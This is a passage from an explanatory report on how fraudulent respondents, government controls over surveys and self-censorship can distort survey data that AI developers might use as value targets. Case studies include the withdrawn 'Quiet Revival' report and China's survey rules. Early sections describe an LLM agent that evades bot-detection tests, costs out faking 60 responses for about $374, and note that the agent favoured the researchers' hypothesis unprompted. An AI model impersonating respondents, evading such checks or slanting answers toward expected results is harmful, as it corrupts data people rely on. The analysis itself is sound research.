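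At the end of the survey, participants also answered something close to a values question, rating how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. After the team removed the suspicious responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different, statistically, from the in-person average. Contamination had nearly doubled the apparent approval of the practice. This question was unusually sensitive to contamination, though, because people who let AI take their surveys have an obvious reason to call it acceptable. Answers to a question about religion might have shifted much less.

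### Is anyone trying to steer the results?

None of this research documents an attempt to change a survey's result with synthetic respondents. The Op4G conspirators and Litman's interviewees wanted money, and Gordon attributes the bots he found to the same kind of fraud that has affected online surveys since they began. Westwood gave his agent political instructions to find out what it would do, so his findings are evidence of what a manipulator could attempt.

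Prevalence studies are poorly suited to finding such an attempt because they sample ordinary responses across whole platforms, while a manipulator would concentrate on one survey. In the earlier example, the 60 false answers were enough to move an average by more than three standard errors, but they were only 4.8% of the responses. If software had written them, a researcher who found a failure rate of 6% or 7% would consider it normal for a good platform.

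The cost of running a bot deters people who fake survey responses for the payment, but it may not deter those who want to manipulate the results. Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests and repeated chances to practise on the survey. The four tests it tried to beat never caught it, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a payment of $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody could make a living this way. But a ministry or a movement that wanted 60 false responses could run the agent for about $374. It would cost more to learn which tests a survey's researchers planned to use and to get 60 accounts into the sample. Changing the tests from one survey wave to the next would make them harder to predict.

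Agents can also bias a result when their owners only want the fee. Westwood gave his agent an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike against a country that isn't a democracy. The agent guessed the researchers' hypothesis in most trials, and its answers favoured that hypothesis even though nobody had told it to help the researchers. Its support for a strike was 34 percentage points higher when the target was not a democracy, compared with 9 points among people in an earlier study.

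The agent's answers to the Need for Chaos scale, a psychological measure of the wish to see society's institutions torn down, were also slanted. Some real people endorse two of the scale's statements, but the agent never did, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to avoid socially undesirable positions. If fraudsters used such agents in a survey that a developer later used as a value target, the developer would be training a new model partly on values that another company had given an older one, while believing that they came from the public.

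## What happened when a contaminated survey reported a religious revival?

People who fake survey answers for money can distort a survey's findings about a country, even if they don't care about the result. This seems to have happened in a study of churchgoing that the polling company YouGov ran for the Bible Society, a Christian charity.

YouGov questioned 19,101 adults in England and Wales in 2018 and another 13,146 in late 2024, all through its online opt-in panel. The Bible Society published the comparison in April 2025 as *The Quiet Revival*. It reported that the share of adults who called themselves Christian and attended church at least monthly had risen from 8% to 12%, and from 4% to 16% among 18- to 24-year-olds. Moul (2026), in *They Basically Refused Any Kind Of Public Debate On This*, gives a rise from 4% to 21% for young men and notes that the national rise implied about two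 million more churchgoers.

Chance could not explain these figures. With samples this large, a rise from 8% to 12% is almost 12 times its standard error before allowing for weighting, but that calculation assumes that respondents were who they said they were.

### A year of objections

Humanists UK made the first public objection three days after publication, pointing out that attendance records from the Church of England and the Catholic Church showed large declines. The group campaigns for non-religious people, so it had its own interest in the result. In July it found that other YouGov polls contradicted the report. According to its *Religious revival claims fatally undermined by contradictory data* (2025), YouGov told the group that "survey design and weighting" probably explained the discrepancy.

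Some Christians were sceptical too. In November the journalist Tim Wyatt argued in *Premier Christianity* that believing the report meant accepting either that a single poll outweighed decades of church statistics, or that millions of people had joined smaller churches that publish no comparable figures. Fowle, who recounts this in the same magazine, adds that he found neither credible.

Shortly before Christmas, the political scientist John Curtice published figures from a random-sample survey that showed no revival. His paper received no media coverage in its first three weeks, according to Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?*, while news stories kept citing *The Quiet Revival* uncritically. In January 2026, demographers at a meeting that Humanists UK helped organise suggested that junk respondents in YouGov's panel could have skewed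 *The Quiet Revival*'s result.

YouGov rechecked the data when the report first attracted attention and found nothing wrong. In mid-February 2026 it told the Bible Society that it had concerns, and in early March that its own fraud controls had failed. The society withdrew the report on 26 March, 50 weeks after publication and nearly 16 months after fieldwork ended.

The parties disagree about whether it should have taken that long. The Bible Society says it could not have spotted the error. In a statement quoted in The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report* (2026), it says it delayed publication for three months to check the weighting, the possible sampling error and the effect of the questionnaire, but had no access to YouGov's systems for detecting ineligible respondents. YouGov agrees that the society asked about the methods and reported the data accurately. David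 Voas, a sociologist of religion at University College London, replies that experts had spent most of a year explaining that the figures were wrong and what had probably caused the error. He also says YouGov refused requests for the data throughout that time. The society's chief executive, Paul Williams, says it was always willing to engage with critics who argued in good faith, and that some other critics were ideologically opposed to the idea of a growing church.

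The society's checks were sensible, but they mostly covered errors that are common in surveys of real people. With access to the individual answers, Voas might have found suspicious patterns sooner, though even YouGov missed the problem the first time it checked.

### What went wrong in the panel

In its statement, YouGov attributes the contamination to some fraud checks that it had not applied "in the optimal way" and to quotas that left the sample unusually exposed to fraud.

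YouGov's quotas were meant to represent young people from ethnic minorities better, but they also gave impostors more chances to answer in their place. A quota is a set number of respondents of a certain kind. A company with separate quotas for age and ethnicity can meet them with young white people and older black people. YouGov's quotas interlocked, so it needed enough young people from each ethnic group. This made sense because young people from minorities are among the most likely to attend the newer evangelical and charismatic churches. But a panel has few genuine members of such groups, so a company that is short of young black respondents will invite almost anyone who claims to be one. Fraudsters claim to belong to these groups because they expect more invitations and rewards. Voas told Moul that someone in Bangalore could use software that hides their location to pose as an 18-year-old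 Londoner.

The Bible Society describes a bigger failure than YouGov does. Church Times' *Bible Society says its Quiet Revival report was based on a ‘faulty’ survey* (2026) quotes Williams as saying that YouGov "failed to activate" key quality controls. These should have removed people outside the UK, people who took the survey more than once and people who answered at random. He told journalists that "the whole sample was damaged", according to Religion News Service's *UK’s Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival*. YouGov says there were fraudulent respondents in specific demographic groups, enough to make "a few points difference to the key result".

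An analyst might still be able to use the rest of the sample if the fraud was confined to a few groups. But the key result was a rise of only four points, so an error of a few points could account for most or all of it. YouGov cannot apply all of its newer checks to the 2024 data and says it can't tell what the full effect was. The Bible Society, as quoted by The Daily Declaration, says it is impossible to establish how many respondents, or which ones, should have been excluded.

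The number of fake respondents need not have been large. If true churchgoing was still 8% and every fake respondent claimed to attend monthly, about 570 fakes among the 13,146 respondents would have produced the reported 12%, ignoring weighting. If only half the fakes claimed this, about 1,250 would have been needed. In the youngest group, where the starting figure was 4%, a rise to 16% would have required at least one respondent in eight to be fake. These figures are illustrative, since neither organisation has published a count of fake respondents.

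### What random samples show

The best comparison is British Social Attitudes, an annual survey by the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), which picks households at random from a list of postal addresses. Its 2024 fieldwork ended on 27 October, according to Humanists UK's *Non-religion is the new normal* (2026), about a week before YouGov's began. The official Labour Force Survey also draws addresses at random and reaches more than 50,000 people in a typical quarter, but its only question on religion is about identity. Pew Research Center analysed both of these random-sample surveys.

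| Measure | Survey | 2018 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly churchgoers, all adults | YouGov | 8% | 12% (2024) |
| Monthly churchgoers, all adults | British Social Attitudes | 12% | 9% (2024) |
| Monthly churchgoers, aged 18–24 | YouGov | 4% | 16% (2024) |
| Monthly churchgoers, aged 18–34 | British Social Attitudes | 8% | 6% (2024) |
| Christian identity, all adults | Labour Force Survey | 54% | 44% (2025) |
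| Christian identity, aged 18–34 | Labour Force Survey | 37% | 28% (2025) |

YouGov's 12% for 2024 looks plausible by itself, since British Social Attitudes had found the same percentage six years earlier. The two surveys differ more in the direction of change than in the level, so someone who checked only the new figure could easily have accepted it.

The random samples also have weaknesses. British Social Attitudes interviewed people at home until 2020 and has surveyed them mostly online since then. Some people may claim to attend church more often when they speak to an interviewer in person, so part of the fall since 2018 could come from the change of method. The survey also had only 736 respondents aged 18 to 34 in 2024. That was too few to tell whether a fall from 8% to 6% was real, but more than enough to detect a change as large as the tripling that YouGov reported in this age group.

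Data collected since the change of method also show no revival. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight*, the share of under-35s who attend a Christian service every week stayed between 3% and 5% from 2017 to 2025. The Church of England's own counts, which don't depend on a survey, show average weekly attendance falling from 854,000 in 2019 to 707,000 in 2025, according to the preliminary figures in Humanists UK's *Only 4 in 100 under-35s attend church regularly*. *The Quiet Revival* did not claim that the Church of England was growing, so Wyatt asked where the millions of new worshippers had gone.

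The Labour Force Survey is weaker evidence against the report, because a country can have fewer Christians who go to church more often. *The Quiet Revival* itself found that Christian identity had fallen. But if 28% of young adults are Christian and 16% go to church monthly, more than half of young Christians must go regularly. In the British Social Attitudes survey, that share was 26% in both 2024 and 2025.

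The Bible Society still believes something has changed, and points to rising Bible sales and adult baptisms. The Church of England baptised about 900 more teenagers and adults in 2025 than in 2024, but that is small compared with the supposed increase of two million churchgoers. The society also argues that young Christians are now more committed than older ones. NatCen finds that Christians under 35 are more likely than those over 55 to attend church monthly, by an average of six percentage points since the pandemic. The gap was seven points before the pandemic, so it can't be a sign of a recent revival.

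The Bible Society and YouGov agreed to repeat the survey in 2026 with the missing safeguards in place, and the society also planned random-sample surveys. Williams said in Psephizo's *What has happened to the Quiet Revival?* that he expected to publish the results "probably in October". No results appear to have come out by early December 2026.

### If an AI had followed the survey

No developer is known to have used these figures as a value target. Suppose a developer had kept a time-indexed target for how religious young Britons are, used monthly churchgoing as one measure, and updated the target when *The Quiet Revival* appeared.

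The effect would have depended on the type of target. If the developer had trained the model on the full distribution of answers, a model asked to speak for 100 young Britons would have produced about 16 churchgoers instead of four. It might also have become more likely to assume that a young British user would welcome religious advice. If the developer had closed only 30% of the gap at each update, the target would have risen to 7.6% after one update, still almost double its old value. A target based only on the most common answer would not have changed, because most young people in the survey still didn't go to church regularly, but it would have ignored churchgoers whether they made up 4% or 16% of the group.

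The error would have lasted at least 50 weeks, or nearly 16 months if the developer had received the data as soon as fieldwork ended. Without the withdrawal, it could have lasted until the next survey in the series, and the previous two were six years apart. After the withdrawal, the developer would have had to discard the 2024 results rather than correct them, because nobody knows which answers were false. It would then have had to go back to the 2018 figure or switch to another survey, and retrain the model.

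Church attendance records cast doubt on the survey's result within three days, but proof of fraud took more than eleven months, and only YouGov could provide it. A developer who waited for that proof would have kept the false target for almost a year. Requiring a random sample to confirm any large change before following it would have prevented the developer from adopting the target at all.

That second policy has a drawback, because some surprising changes are real. In October 2026, Pew reported that 41% of Americans aged 18 to 22 attend religious services at least monthly, compared with 27% of those a few years older. The data were nationally representative, and Pew's researchers said they couldn't yet tell whether the result was "a turning point or a blip in the data", according to Christian Today's *Is religion making a comeback among young Americans?*. If the change proves lasting, a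 cautious developer would have missed its start.

Checking the result against other opt-in polls could have given it false support. Pew lists several that also found surprisingly religious young Britons, including a YouGov series in which belief in God among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 16% in 2021 to 45% in January 2025. Polls can agree and still all be wrong if the same kinds of bogus respondents fill their panels.

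Fifty weeks is probably closer to the best case than to the typical one. Churches count the people who attend, so the survey could be compared with records that don't exist for most values questions. The claim was also famous and had determined critics, and YouGov says it re-examined the data because of the continuing scrutiny. An error in one of a hundred questions in a training set would make no headlines, and the people who knew the subject best might never learn that anyone was using the figure.

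The case is much weaker evidence about strategic manipulation. YouGov attributes the false accounts to people seeking rewards, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone wanted to make Christianity look more popular. The fake respondents may have raised the figure unintentionally, since almost any careless answering raises a figure as low as 4%. They also had no reason to keep the change small enough to be believable. Someone who wanted to mislead an AI about young Britons could have aimed for a rise of two points instead of twelve, and Humanists UK might never have questioned it.

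## How can a government shape a survey before anyone answers it?

The impostors in YouGov's panel could choose only their answers, but a government can decide who may run a survey, what they may ask, where they may go and who sees the results. A survey can then give a false picture of a country even if every respondent is real and truthful. China is a good example because its government publishes the rules.

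### Getting a survey approved in China

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) apply to any survey that a foreign organisation commissions, funds or helps to run, and to any survey whose results will go to one. As worded, they would cover the World Values Survey even if a Chinese university paid for every interview, because the data go to an association with its secretariat in Vienna. The rules still appear to be in use, since the Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Statistics (2025) cited them as a legal basis for how it handles permits.

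Foreign organisations may not survey people in China directly. They have to work through an institution with a three-year licence for foreign-related surveys. To get one, an institution normally needs three completed projects or 300,000 yuan of survey business in the previous year, a strict security system, and no major offence in the past two years. A foreign organisation's own office in China can get a licence for market research on its products, but not for social surveys.

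This distinction would matter to an AI company. Market research covers information about goods and commercial services, and almost anything else researchers learn from questionnaires or interviews counts as a social survey. A foreign company that wanted to know which chatbot Chinese customers prefer would need only a licensed firm. If it wanted to know what they think children owe their parents, it would also need *question approval*, which means an authority has to clear the questionnaire before fieldwork.

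The licensed institution applies for this approval by submitting the questionnaire, the contract with the foreign partner, and a plan that states the survey's purpose, content, timing, respondents and methods. The National Bureau of Statistics of China decides on surveys that cover more than one province, and provincial statistics offices decide on the rest. The bureau's specification for handling these permits (*行政许可事项实施规范*) gives officials 20 working days to decide, which they can extend by ten. The procedure involves no expert review or public notice. Researchers who later change a question must submit the new version for approval.

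The grounds for refusal include endangering national unity, violating the state's religious policy, undermining social stability, harming the public interest and spreading "any cult or superstitions". An official could apply some of these to almost any question about religion or politics. Officials must give refused applicants written reasons, but they don't have to publish them. Someone who downloads the data therefore can't tell whether an official removed a question or the researchers left it out because they expected trouble.

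The fine for running a non-profit social survey without approval is only 500 to 1,000 yuan, and for a commercial survey it can't exceed 30,000. A licensed institution has more to fear from losing its business, since a major offence would bar it for two years from applying for a licence.

### Reaching places and people

Approval of a questionnaire doesn't guarantee access to the people researchers want to interview. The political scientist Lily Tsai ran a survey of rural China in 2001, under an earlier version of the rules. She explains in *Quantitative Research and Issues of Political Sensitivity in Rural China* that foreigners could not administer surveys themselves, so she needed Chinese researchers to vouch for her. Those researchers needed local officials willing to host a foreign graduate student, and they found them only in county governments. Tsai picked two neighbouring counties in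 each of four provinces, then drew a random sample of villages within each county.

She fully controlled the questionnaire and the sampling within those eight counties, so official control was far from total. But choosing villages at random within them can't make the sample represent counties that had no chance of being selected. Her survey also asked village officials about local institutions and services, and it is 25 years old, so it is better evidence of the problem of access than of how the World Values Survey works in China today.

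Suppose researchers can't reach places where a share *u* of the population lives. If a share *r* of people in the other places hold some view, and a share *s* in the closed ones, the national result is wrong by

*u*(*r* − *s*).

If 5% of people live in the closed places, and 40% of them have confidence in the government compared with 90% of people elsewhere, the survey result will be 90% when the true figure is 87.5%. Leaving out the closed places would hardly change a national target, but a developer who used the national figure for a minority concentrated in those places would overstate that minority's confidence in the government by up to 50 points.

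Officials can also influence a sample through the lists researchers use. Chinese survey teams traditionally drew names from household registration records, which were often incomplete and politically difficult to use, according to American Affairs' *The “Surprise” of Authoritarian Resilience in China*. Migrants, who may not be registered where they live, can make up 30% to 50% of the population in cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen. Since 2004, many teams have instead used GPS to choose locations and sampled the people living there, registered or not. This removes the need for an official list, though interviewers still have to get into the area.

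Local conditions can also lead researchers to drop questions without being ordered to. A township official in Hebei province told Tsai openly that the county government feared the spread of underground churches. He then volunteered that Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, was not active in the area. Tsai took this as a sign that asking about the movement would be taboo. She warns that asking a taboo question can prevent a researcher from asking about subjects that are merely sensitive. To protect the rest of its survey, a team might therefore leave out more than the authorities would have removed.

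### After the interviews

The Chinese rules do not require researchers to get their results approved before publishing them. But a licensed institution must keep records of its foreign-related surveys, and it risks a fine if it does not submit to official inspection and hand over relevant materials. The ban on surveys that might reveal information harmful to "the national interest" is vague enough to worry a cautious researcher with an embarrassing result.

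Yang Guansan's career shows what can happen to a pollster when politics changes. In 1987 his team at a government think tank ran China's first opinion survey to use a national random sample of urban residents. The prime minister, Zhao Ziyang, wanted to monitor the public mood during his economic reforms. By early 1989 the surveys showed rapidly growing discontent over inflation, unemployment and inefficient government, and Yang sent Zhao a secret report warning of unrest. The Tiananmen protests began that April. After the army suppressed them and Zhao fell from power, investigators found the report on Zhao's desk. According to American Affairs, the authorities blamed Yang for instigating the unrest and sent him to a prison for high-level political prisoners.

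Yang had worked for the losing side in a power struggle, so we can't attribute his imprisonment to the survey results alone. He was free by 1991 and ran the survey twice more before leaving to trade futures. But other pollsters would have learned that an accurate warning could later count as evidence against them, and a government that can frighten pollsters this way doesn't need to edit their data.

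### Questions missing from the country files

The standard questionnaire for wave 7 of the World Values Survey has 290 numbered questions. The file that the World Values Survey (2023) released for China, with answers from 3,036 people in 2018, is missing 42 of them. Three of the missing questions cover confidence in the World Trade Organization, whether international organisations should be effective or democratic, and what Amnesty International does. Another eleven form a block on elections, including whether officials count the votes fairly.

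The Chinese team still asked many political questions. These covered confidence in the government, the courts and the police, corruption among state authorities, respect for human rights, and how democratically the country is governed. The team also asked whether army rule would be a good thing, whether people had taken part in demonstrations, and whether they believed in God. Some of the gaps may be harmless. Six missing numbers follow a question about whether the respondent is an immigrant, and the team added its own question about being born in another part of China, which may have seemed more useful. The file gives no reason for any of the omissions.

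The World Values Survey's documentation for Egypt in the previous wave, from 2012, lists 16 codes for variables that the team excluded from the questionnaire "for security reasons". One of the dashes in the list may indicate a range, in which case the team excluded 22 variables. The documentation doesn't specify who considered them a security risk.

The World Values Survey (2023) file for Egypt shows that the country's wave 7 questionnaire included the three questions about international organisations that are missing in China. Authoritarian governments therefore don't all leave the same gaps, and a developer has to check each country and wave separately. The Egyptian file has 71 more variables than the Chinese one, but that doesn't show how many more questions were asked, because both totals include indexes that analysts calculated from the answers.

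### Copied interviews

A fieldwork agency that depends on the government for its licence might also give in to pressure to invent interviews. The easiest way to make a believable one is to copy a real interview and change a few answers. To look for copies, an analyst can compare each respondent with everyone else in the sample and calculate

*M*ᵢ = max(*k*ᵢⱼ/*Q*),

where *Q* is the number of questions, *k*ᵢⱼ is the number on which respondents *i* and *j* gave the same answer, and the maximum is taken over all the other respondents *j*. If *M*ᵢ exceeds some threshold, such as 85%, the interview is suspicious.

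Honest respondents can fail this test, especially when the questionnaire is short. Suppose every question has two equally popular answers, and people's answers to different questions are unrelated. A sample of 1,200 people contains 719,400 pairs. With 100 questions, almost certainly no pair would agree on 85 or more. With 20 questions, about 930 pairs would agree on at least 17, and 79% of honest respondents would have a near-duplicate in the sample.

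Similar opinions cause the same problem in long questionnaires. If two people have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, about one pair in eight will agree on at least 85. Parts of the Egyptian file are even more uniform. The survey asked 1,200 Egyptians whether they belonged to each of twelve kinds of organisation. For each kind, at least 1,099 said no. The other answers, including refusals, total 356 across all twelve questions, so at least 844 people said no to every one.

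The "no" answers could be accurate in a country where few people join organisations, but an interviewer who skipped the questions and ticked "no" would have produced the same pattern. The test for near-duplicates can also miss fraud. Someone who knows the threshold is 85% can copy an interview and change 16 answers out of 100. A language model could write each interview from scratch, as Westwood's agent did, and produce no more near-duplicates than expected among real people. Interview recordings or return visits to respondents would provide better evidence, if the government let someone independent check them.

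### What a developer does with a missing question

A question that respondents don't answer is easier to deal with than one that nobody asked. If a share *a* of the sample gives an answer, and a share *p* of those people express confidence in an institution, then the figure for the whole sample must lie between

*ap* and *ap* + (1 − *a*).

In China in 2007, 1,862 people gave a usable answer about confidence in the government and 129 did not, according to the World Values Survey (2021). Counting all 129 as lacking confidence gives the lower limit for the share of people who have confidence, and counting them all as having it gives the upper limit. The two limits are only 6.5 percentage points apart.

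In Egypt's wave 7 survey, by contrast, 821 of the 1,200 respondents said they didn't know how much confidence they had in the World Trade Organization or gave no answer. Only 57 expressed a great deal or quite a lot of confidence, which is 15% of those with an opinion, but the limits for the whole sample are 5% and 73%. Most of the 821 had probably never thought about the organisation, so a developer who ignored them would attribute opinions to people who have none. If a survey omits a question, *a* is zero and the limits are 0% and 100%.

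Suppose a government removes the survey question about confidence in the government, and only 30% of its citizens would have expressed any. In the same survey, 80% express confidence in the army, 70% in the police and 60% in the courts. In three neighbouring countries, 70%, 60% and 50% express confidence in the government, which is on average five points below confidence in the police. A developer who wants a value target for the country then has three main choices.

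| Developer's choice | Confidence in the government | Average confidence in the four institutions |
|---|---|---|
| None needed, because the survey asked | 30% | 60% |
| Drop the question | No figure | 70%, from the other three |
| Borrow the regional average | 60% | 67.5% |
| Let a model fill in the answer | 65% | 69% |

Dropping the question seems the most honest choice, and a developer who publishes the gap misleads nobody about that question. But any average across institutions then leaves out the least trusted one, which makes the country look more content. The chatbot will still use whatever it learned elsewhere to answer users who ask whether people there trust their government, and a benchmark based on the survey won't show whether that answer is right.

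If developers fill in a country's missing answer with a regional average, its neighbours' answers stand in for its own. CultureLLM did something similar when it averaged answers from Jordan and Iraq to get a single label for "Arabic culture", although not to fill a gap. If either country had left out a question, the label for that question would have come from the other country alone.

A government that knew about this rule could remove a question whenever it expected a below-average result, and others could then do the same. Suppose the true figures in five countries are 80%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 20%, and the developer fills each gap with the average of the countries that still ask. The country at 20% would get 57.5% if it alone dropped the question, and the one at 40% would get 52.5% if it alone did. Once both have dropped it, the country at 50% could get 70% by doing the same, or the one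 at 60% could get 65%. If those two also drop it, only the most popular government still allows the question, and the developer assigns 80% to all five countries.

A developer could reverse this incentive by assuming the worst about any missing answer. Governments with moderately good results would then want to keep the question. But the developer would also be assuming the worst about countries whose researchers had left the question out for lack of time or money.

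The third choice is to let a model estimate the answer. In the example, confidence in the government is usually five points below confidence in the police in neighbouring countries, so a statistical model based on their data predicts 65%. This estimate is too high because people in this country trust their police much more than their government. If officials kept the question about the police because they expected a good result, they also chose the evidence for the estimate.

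If a government keeps a question out of a survey, a developer could ask a language model to predict the country's answers. But GPT-5.4's predictions of national answers were still noticeably inaccurate when Wedgwood and colleagues tested them on questions with known answers. Nobody can measure the error on a missing question, and the model may be relying on text that the same government has censored or written.

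### Were any of these controls meant for AI?

The documented reasons for these controls concern politics and security. When the Chinese rules came out, officials said the rules protected state secrets and social stability, according to *Statistics Bureau Explains Regulation of Surveys Involving Foreigners* (2004), a report by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China. That was 18 years before ChatGPT, and the rules do not mention AI. Egypt's exclusions also came long before anyone was training chatbots on survey answers. There is no public evidence that any government has refused a survey permit, removed a question or pressured a pollster in order to change an AI's values.

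A developer would face the same gap in the data whatever the government's motive for omitting a question. If a government suppressed a question in 2018 to avoid embarrassment at home, someone who trains a model in 2026 still lacks the answers. The evidence about omitted questions is therefore more relevant to AI than most evidence about paid impostors, because the omissions are in the survey that researchers already use as a target.

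If a survey began to steer a popular foreign chatbot, China could respond under existing law. The application for approval must state the survey's purpose and include the contract with the foreign partner, so officials would learn about the plan before the first interview. They could refuse the whole survey or object to particular questions. This power would be most useful for influencing models that people use abroad, because a government can regulate chatbots offered on its own territory more directly.

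A government has little reason to remove a survey question if it expects favorable answers. In the fourth wave of the World Values Survey, around 2000, respondents in China expressed the highest confidence in political institutions among the countries that American Affairs compared. If developers used such answers to set a model's values, the Chinese government would gain more by keeping the question than by removing it, whether the answers reflected real support or respondents' caution.

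## Do people under authoritarian rule tell interviewers what they think?

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents in the 2018 World Values Survey said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. A developer who trained a model on these answers would teach it that almost everyone in China trusts the government. But some respondents may have hidden their real opinion. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification*, which means misstating one's views because of social or political pressure.

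A state that frightens its citizens into hiding their views from interviewers can distort a value target without tampering with the data. The sample can be random, every respondent real and every answer correctly recorded, so tests for bots or copied interviews would not detect the distortion.

If a share *S* of people support the government, and a share *f* of everyone else claims to, the survey will show support of

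*S* + *f*(1 − *S*).

Suppose 70% of people support the government and a third of the rest pretend to, so the survey shows 80% support. Before the next survey wave, the government arrests its critics. Real support falls to 60%, but three-quarters of the rest now pretend, so the survey shows 90%. A developer who updates the target with each wave would raise it by ten points, even though real support had fallen by ten.

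Living under an authoritarian government isn't enough to make someone lie in a survey. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue that four conditions must hold: respondents have a person or organisation in mind, believe it could find out or guess their answer, think they know which answer it prefers, and expect a different answer to have bad consequences for them.

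All four could easily hold in China. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, asks readers to imagine a stranger at the door asking whether they trust the Communist Party. Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer, but a respondent can't be sure that answering is safe. Other respondents may not be afraid. Truex quotes Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys in China, as saying that respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer.

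### Hiding an opinion in a number

A *list experiment* lets people express a sensitive opinion without stating it. In an invented example, researchers split respondents at random into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which. One group sees three harmless statements, such as one about being a sports fan, and agrees with 1.40 on average. The other group sees the same three plus "I support the government", and agrees with 2.05 on average.

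Because the lists were assigned at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.65 must therefore come from the fourth statement, so about 65% of people support the government. If 90% say they do when asked directly, the 25-point difference is an estimate of how much people overstate their support.

The method protects some people better than others. Someone who agrees with none of the four statements has to report zero, which reveals that they don't support the government. A frightened person might report one instead. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements so that few people would reject all of them.

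### Estimates from China

The largest gaps come from online surveys. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Carter, Carter and Schick, draws on a market research firm's surveys of about 2,000 people in June 2020 and a different 2,000 that November. The firm used quotas to match the census on age, sex, income and province. Respondents answered direct questions before the list experiments.

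Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online in the spring of 2018, just after China removed presidential term limits. They also report results from a list experiment that Wenfang Tang included in the World Values Survey's Chinese interviews in 2012–13.

| Study | Opinion | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
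| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit (neutral answers excluded) | 59.6% | 37% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Says the government works for the people | 91% | about 65% |
| Carter and colleagues, 2020 | Considers China's system of government the best | 86% | just over 50% |

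Carter and colleagues give the average gap as 28.5 points in their introduction and 25.5 in their conclusion. If their estimate for Xi is right, about four in five of the people who didn't support him said they did. To get the same result by inventing supporters, a manipulator would have to fake about four-fifths of the sample.

Robinson and Tannenberg ran four online list experiments for their 2018 working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, and found that direct questions overstated support by 16 to 22 points. Truex gives 24.5 to 26.5 points for the published version.

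Tang found a gap of only four points, which is hard to reconcile with these results, and his is the only list experiment on political trust in China with a nationally representative sample. Carter and colleagues object that some of his harmless statements were easy to check, such as one about attending a sports match every week, which could have made people feel less anonymous. They add that respondents in face-to-face surveys sometimes count the statements on their fingers in front of the interviewer. Nicholson and Huang suggest that the question may also have become more sensitive since 2012.

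Nicholson and Huang's online sample was younger and better educated than the population, despite quotas. Careless answers can also distort the results of online surveys. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so careless answers pull every estimate towards 50%. If 90% of people supported the government but 30% answered the lists at random, the estimate would be 78%.

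Carter and colleagues excluded the fastest and slowest tenth of their respondents, and found similar results when they also removed people who seemed inattentive. Random clicking is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap they found. Truex thinks that surveys almost certainly exaggerate support for the Party, but notes that nobody has yet combined a good national sample with a valid method for asking sensitive questions.

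### Do longer lists lower the estimate?

List experiments are also imprecise. Blair and colleagues show that with *N* respondents, divided equally between the two lists, the standard error is

√[(*S*(1 − *S*) + 4*V* + 4*K*)/(*N* − 1)].

Here *S* is the share of people who hold the sensitive opinion, *V* is the variance in how many harmless statements people agree with, and *K* is the covariance between that number and the sensitive opinion. In the collected studies, *V* averaged 0.75 and *K* averaged 0.025. With 2,000 respondents and *S* at 50%, the list experiment's standard error is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Almost 90% of the list experiment's variance comes from the harmless statements, which are included only to hide each person's answer.

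In samples of 2,000, a gap of four points would be no larger than a typical chance error, but chance can't explain gaps of 25 points. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 1,000 people is likely to be closer to the truth than a direct question only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points.

*Artificial deflation* might explain why list experiments find less support than direct questions do. People tend to undercount when a list is longer, so a fourth item added to a list of three looks less popular than it is. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues found how large this effect can be when they studied support for Vladimir Putin in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. In January 2015, Russians who saw three politicians' names supported 1.11 of them on average, and those who also saw Putin's name supported 1.92. The difference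 puts Putin's support at 81%, close to the 86% who said they supported him when asked directly.

By June 2021 the gap had grown to between 21 and 23 points. To test whether Russians had become more afraid, Frye and colleagues made lists with *placebo* figures, people whom respondents had no obvious reason to lie about. Support for Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, was 61% when they asked directly and 39% in the list experiment. For Fidel Castro it was 56% and 34%. Unless Russians were as nervous about criticising Castro as about criticising Putin, most of the gap came from the method. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some falsification.

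In 2022 they replaced the harmless names with statements, and the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. Carter and colleagues' lists also consisted of statements, and their article reports no placebo test. If Chinese respondents undercounted as much as Russians did, undercounting might account for all of the apparent preference falsification. Carter and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound on real support, because some people may be afraid even when they only have to give a number. But undercounting would make real support higher than the estimates, so they aren't a reliable upper bound.

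One of Carter and colleagues' results seems to withstand this objection and is some evidence of fear. When asked directly, 64% of respondents said they wouldn't protest, and 8% of those gave fear as their reason, or about 5% of everyone. The list experiment put the share of all respondents at nearly 40%, and undercounting would have lowered that estimate. Part of the increase probably reflects the change of question, however. The direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, while someone with both reasons could count the statement about fear in the list.

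Nicholson and Huang's study provides another check because it used the same harmless items for both levels of government. Undercounting should have affected both, yet the gap was 13.7 points for the central government and 5.3 for local government. One would expect this difference if people are more reluctant to criticise Beijing than their own county. But each group had only about 530 people, so the difference between the gaps could also be due to chance.

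### People who don't answer

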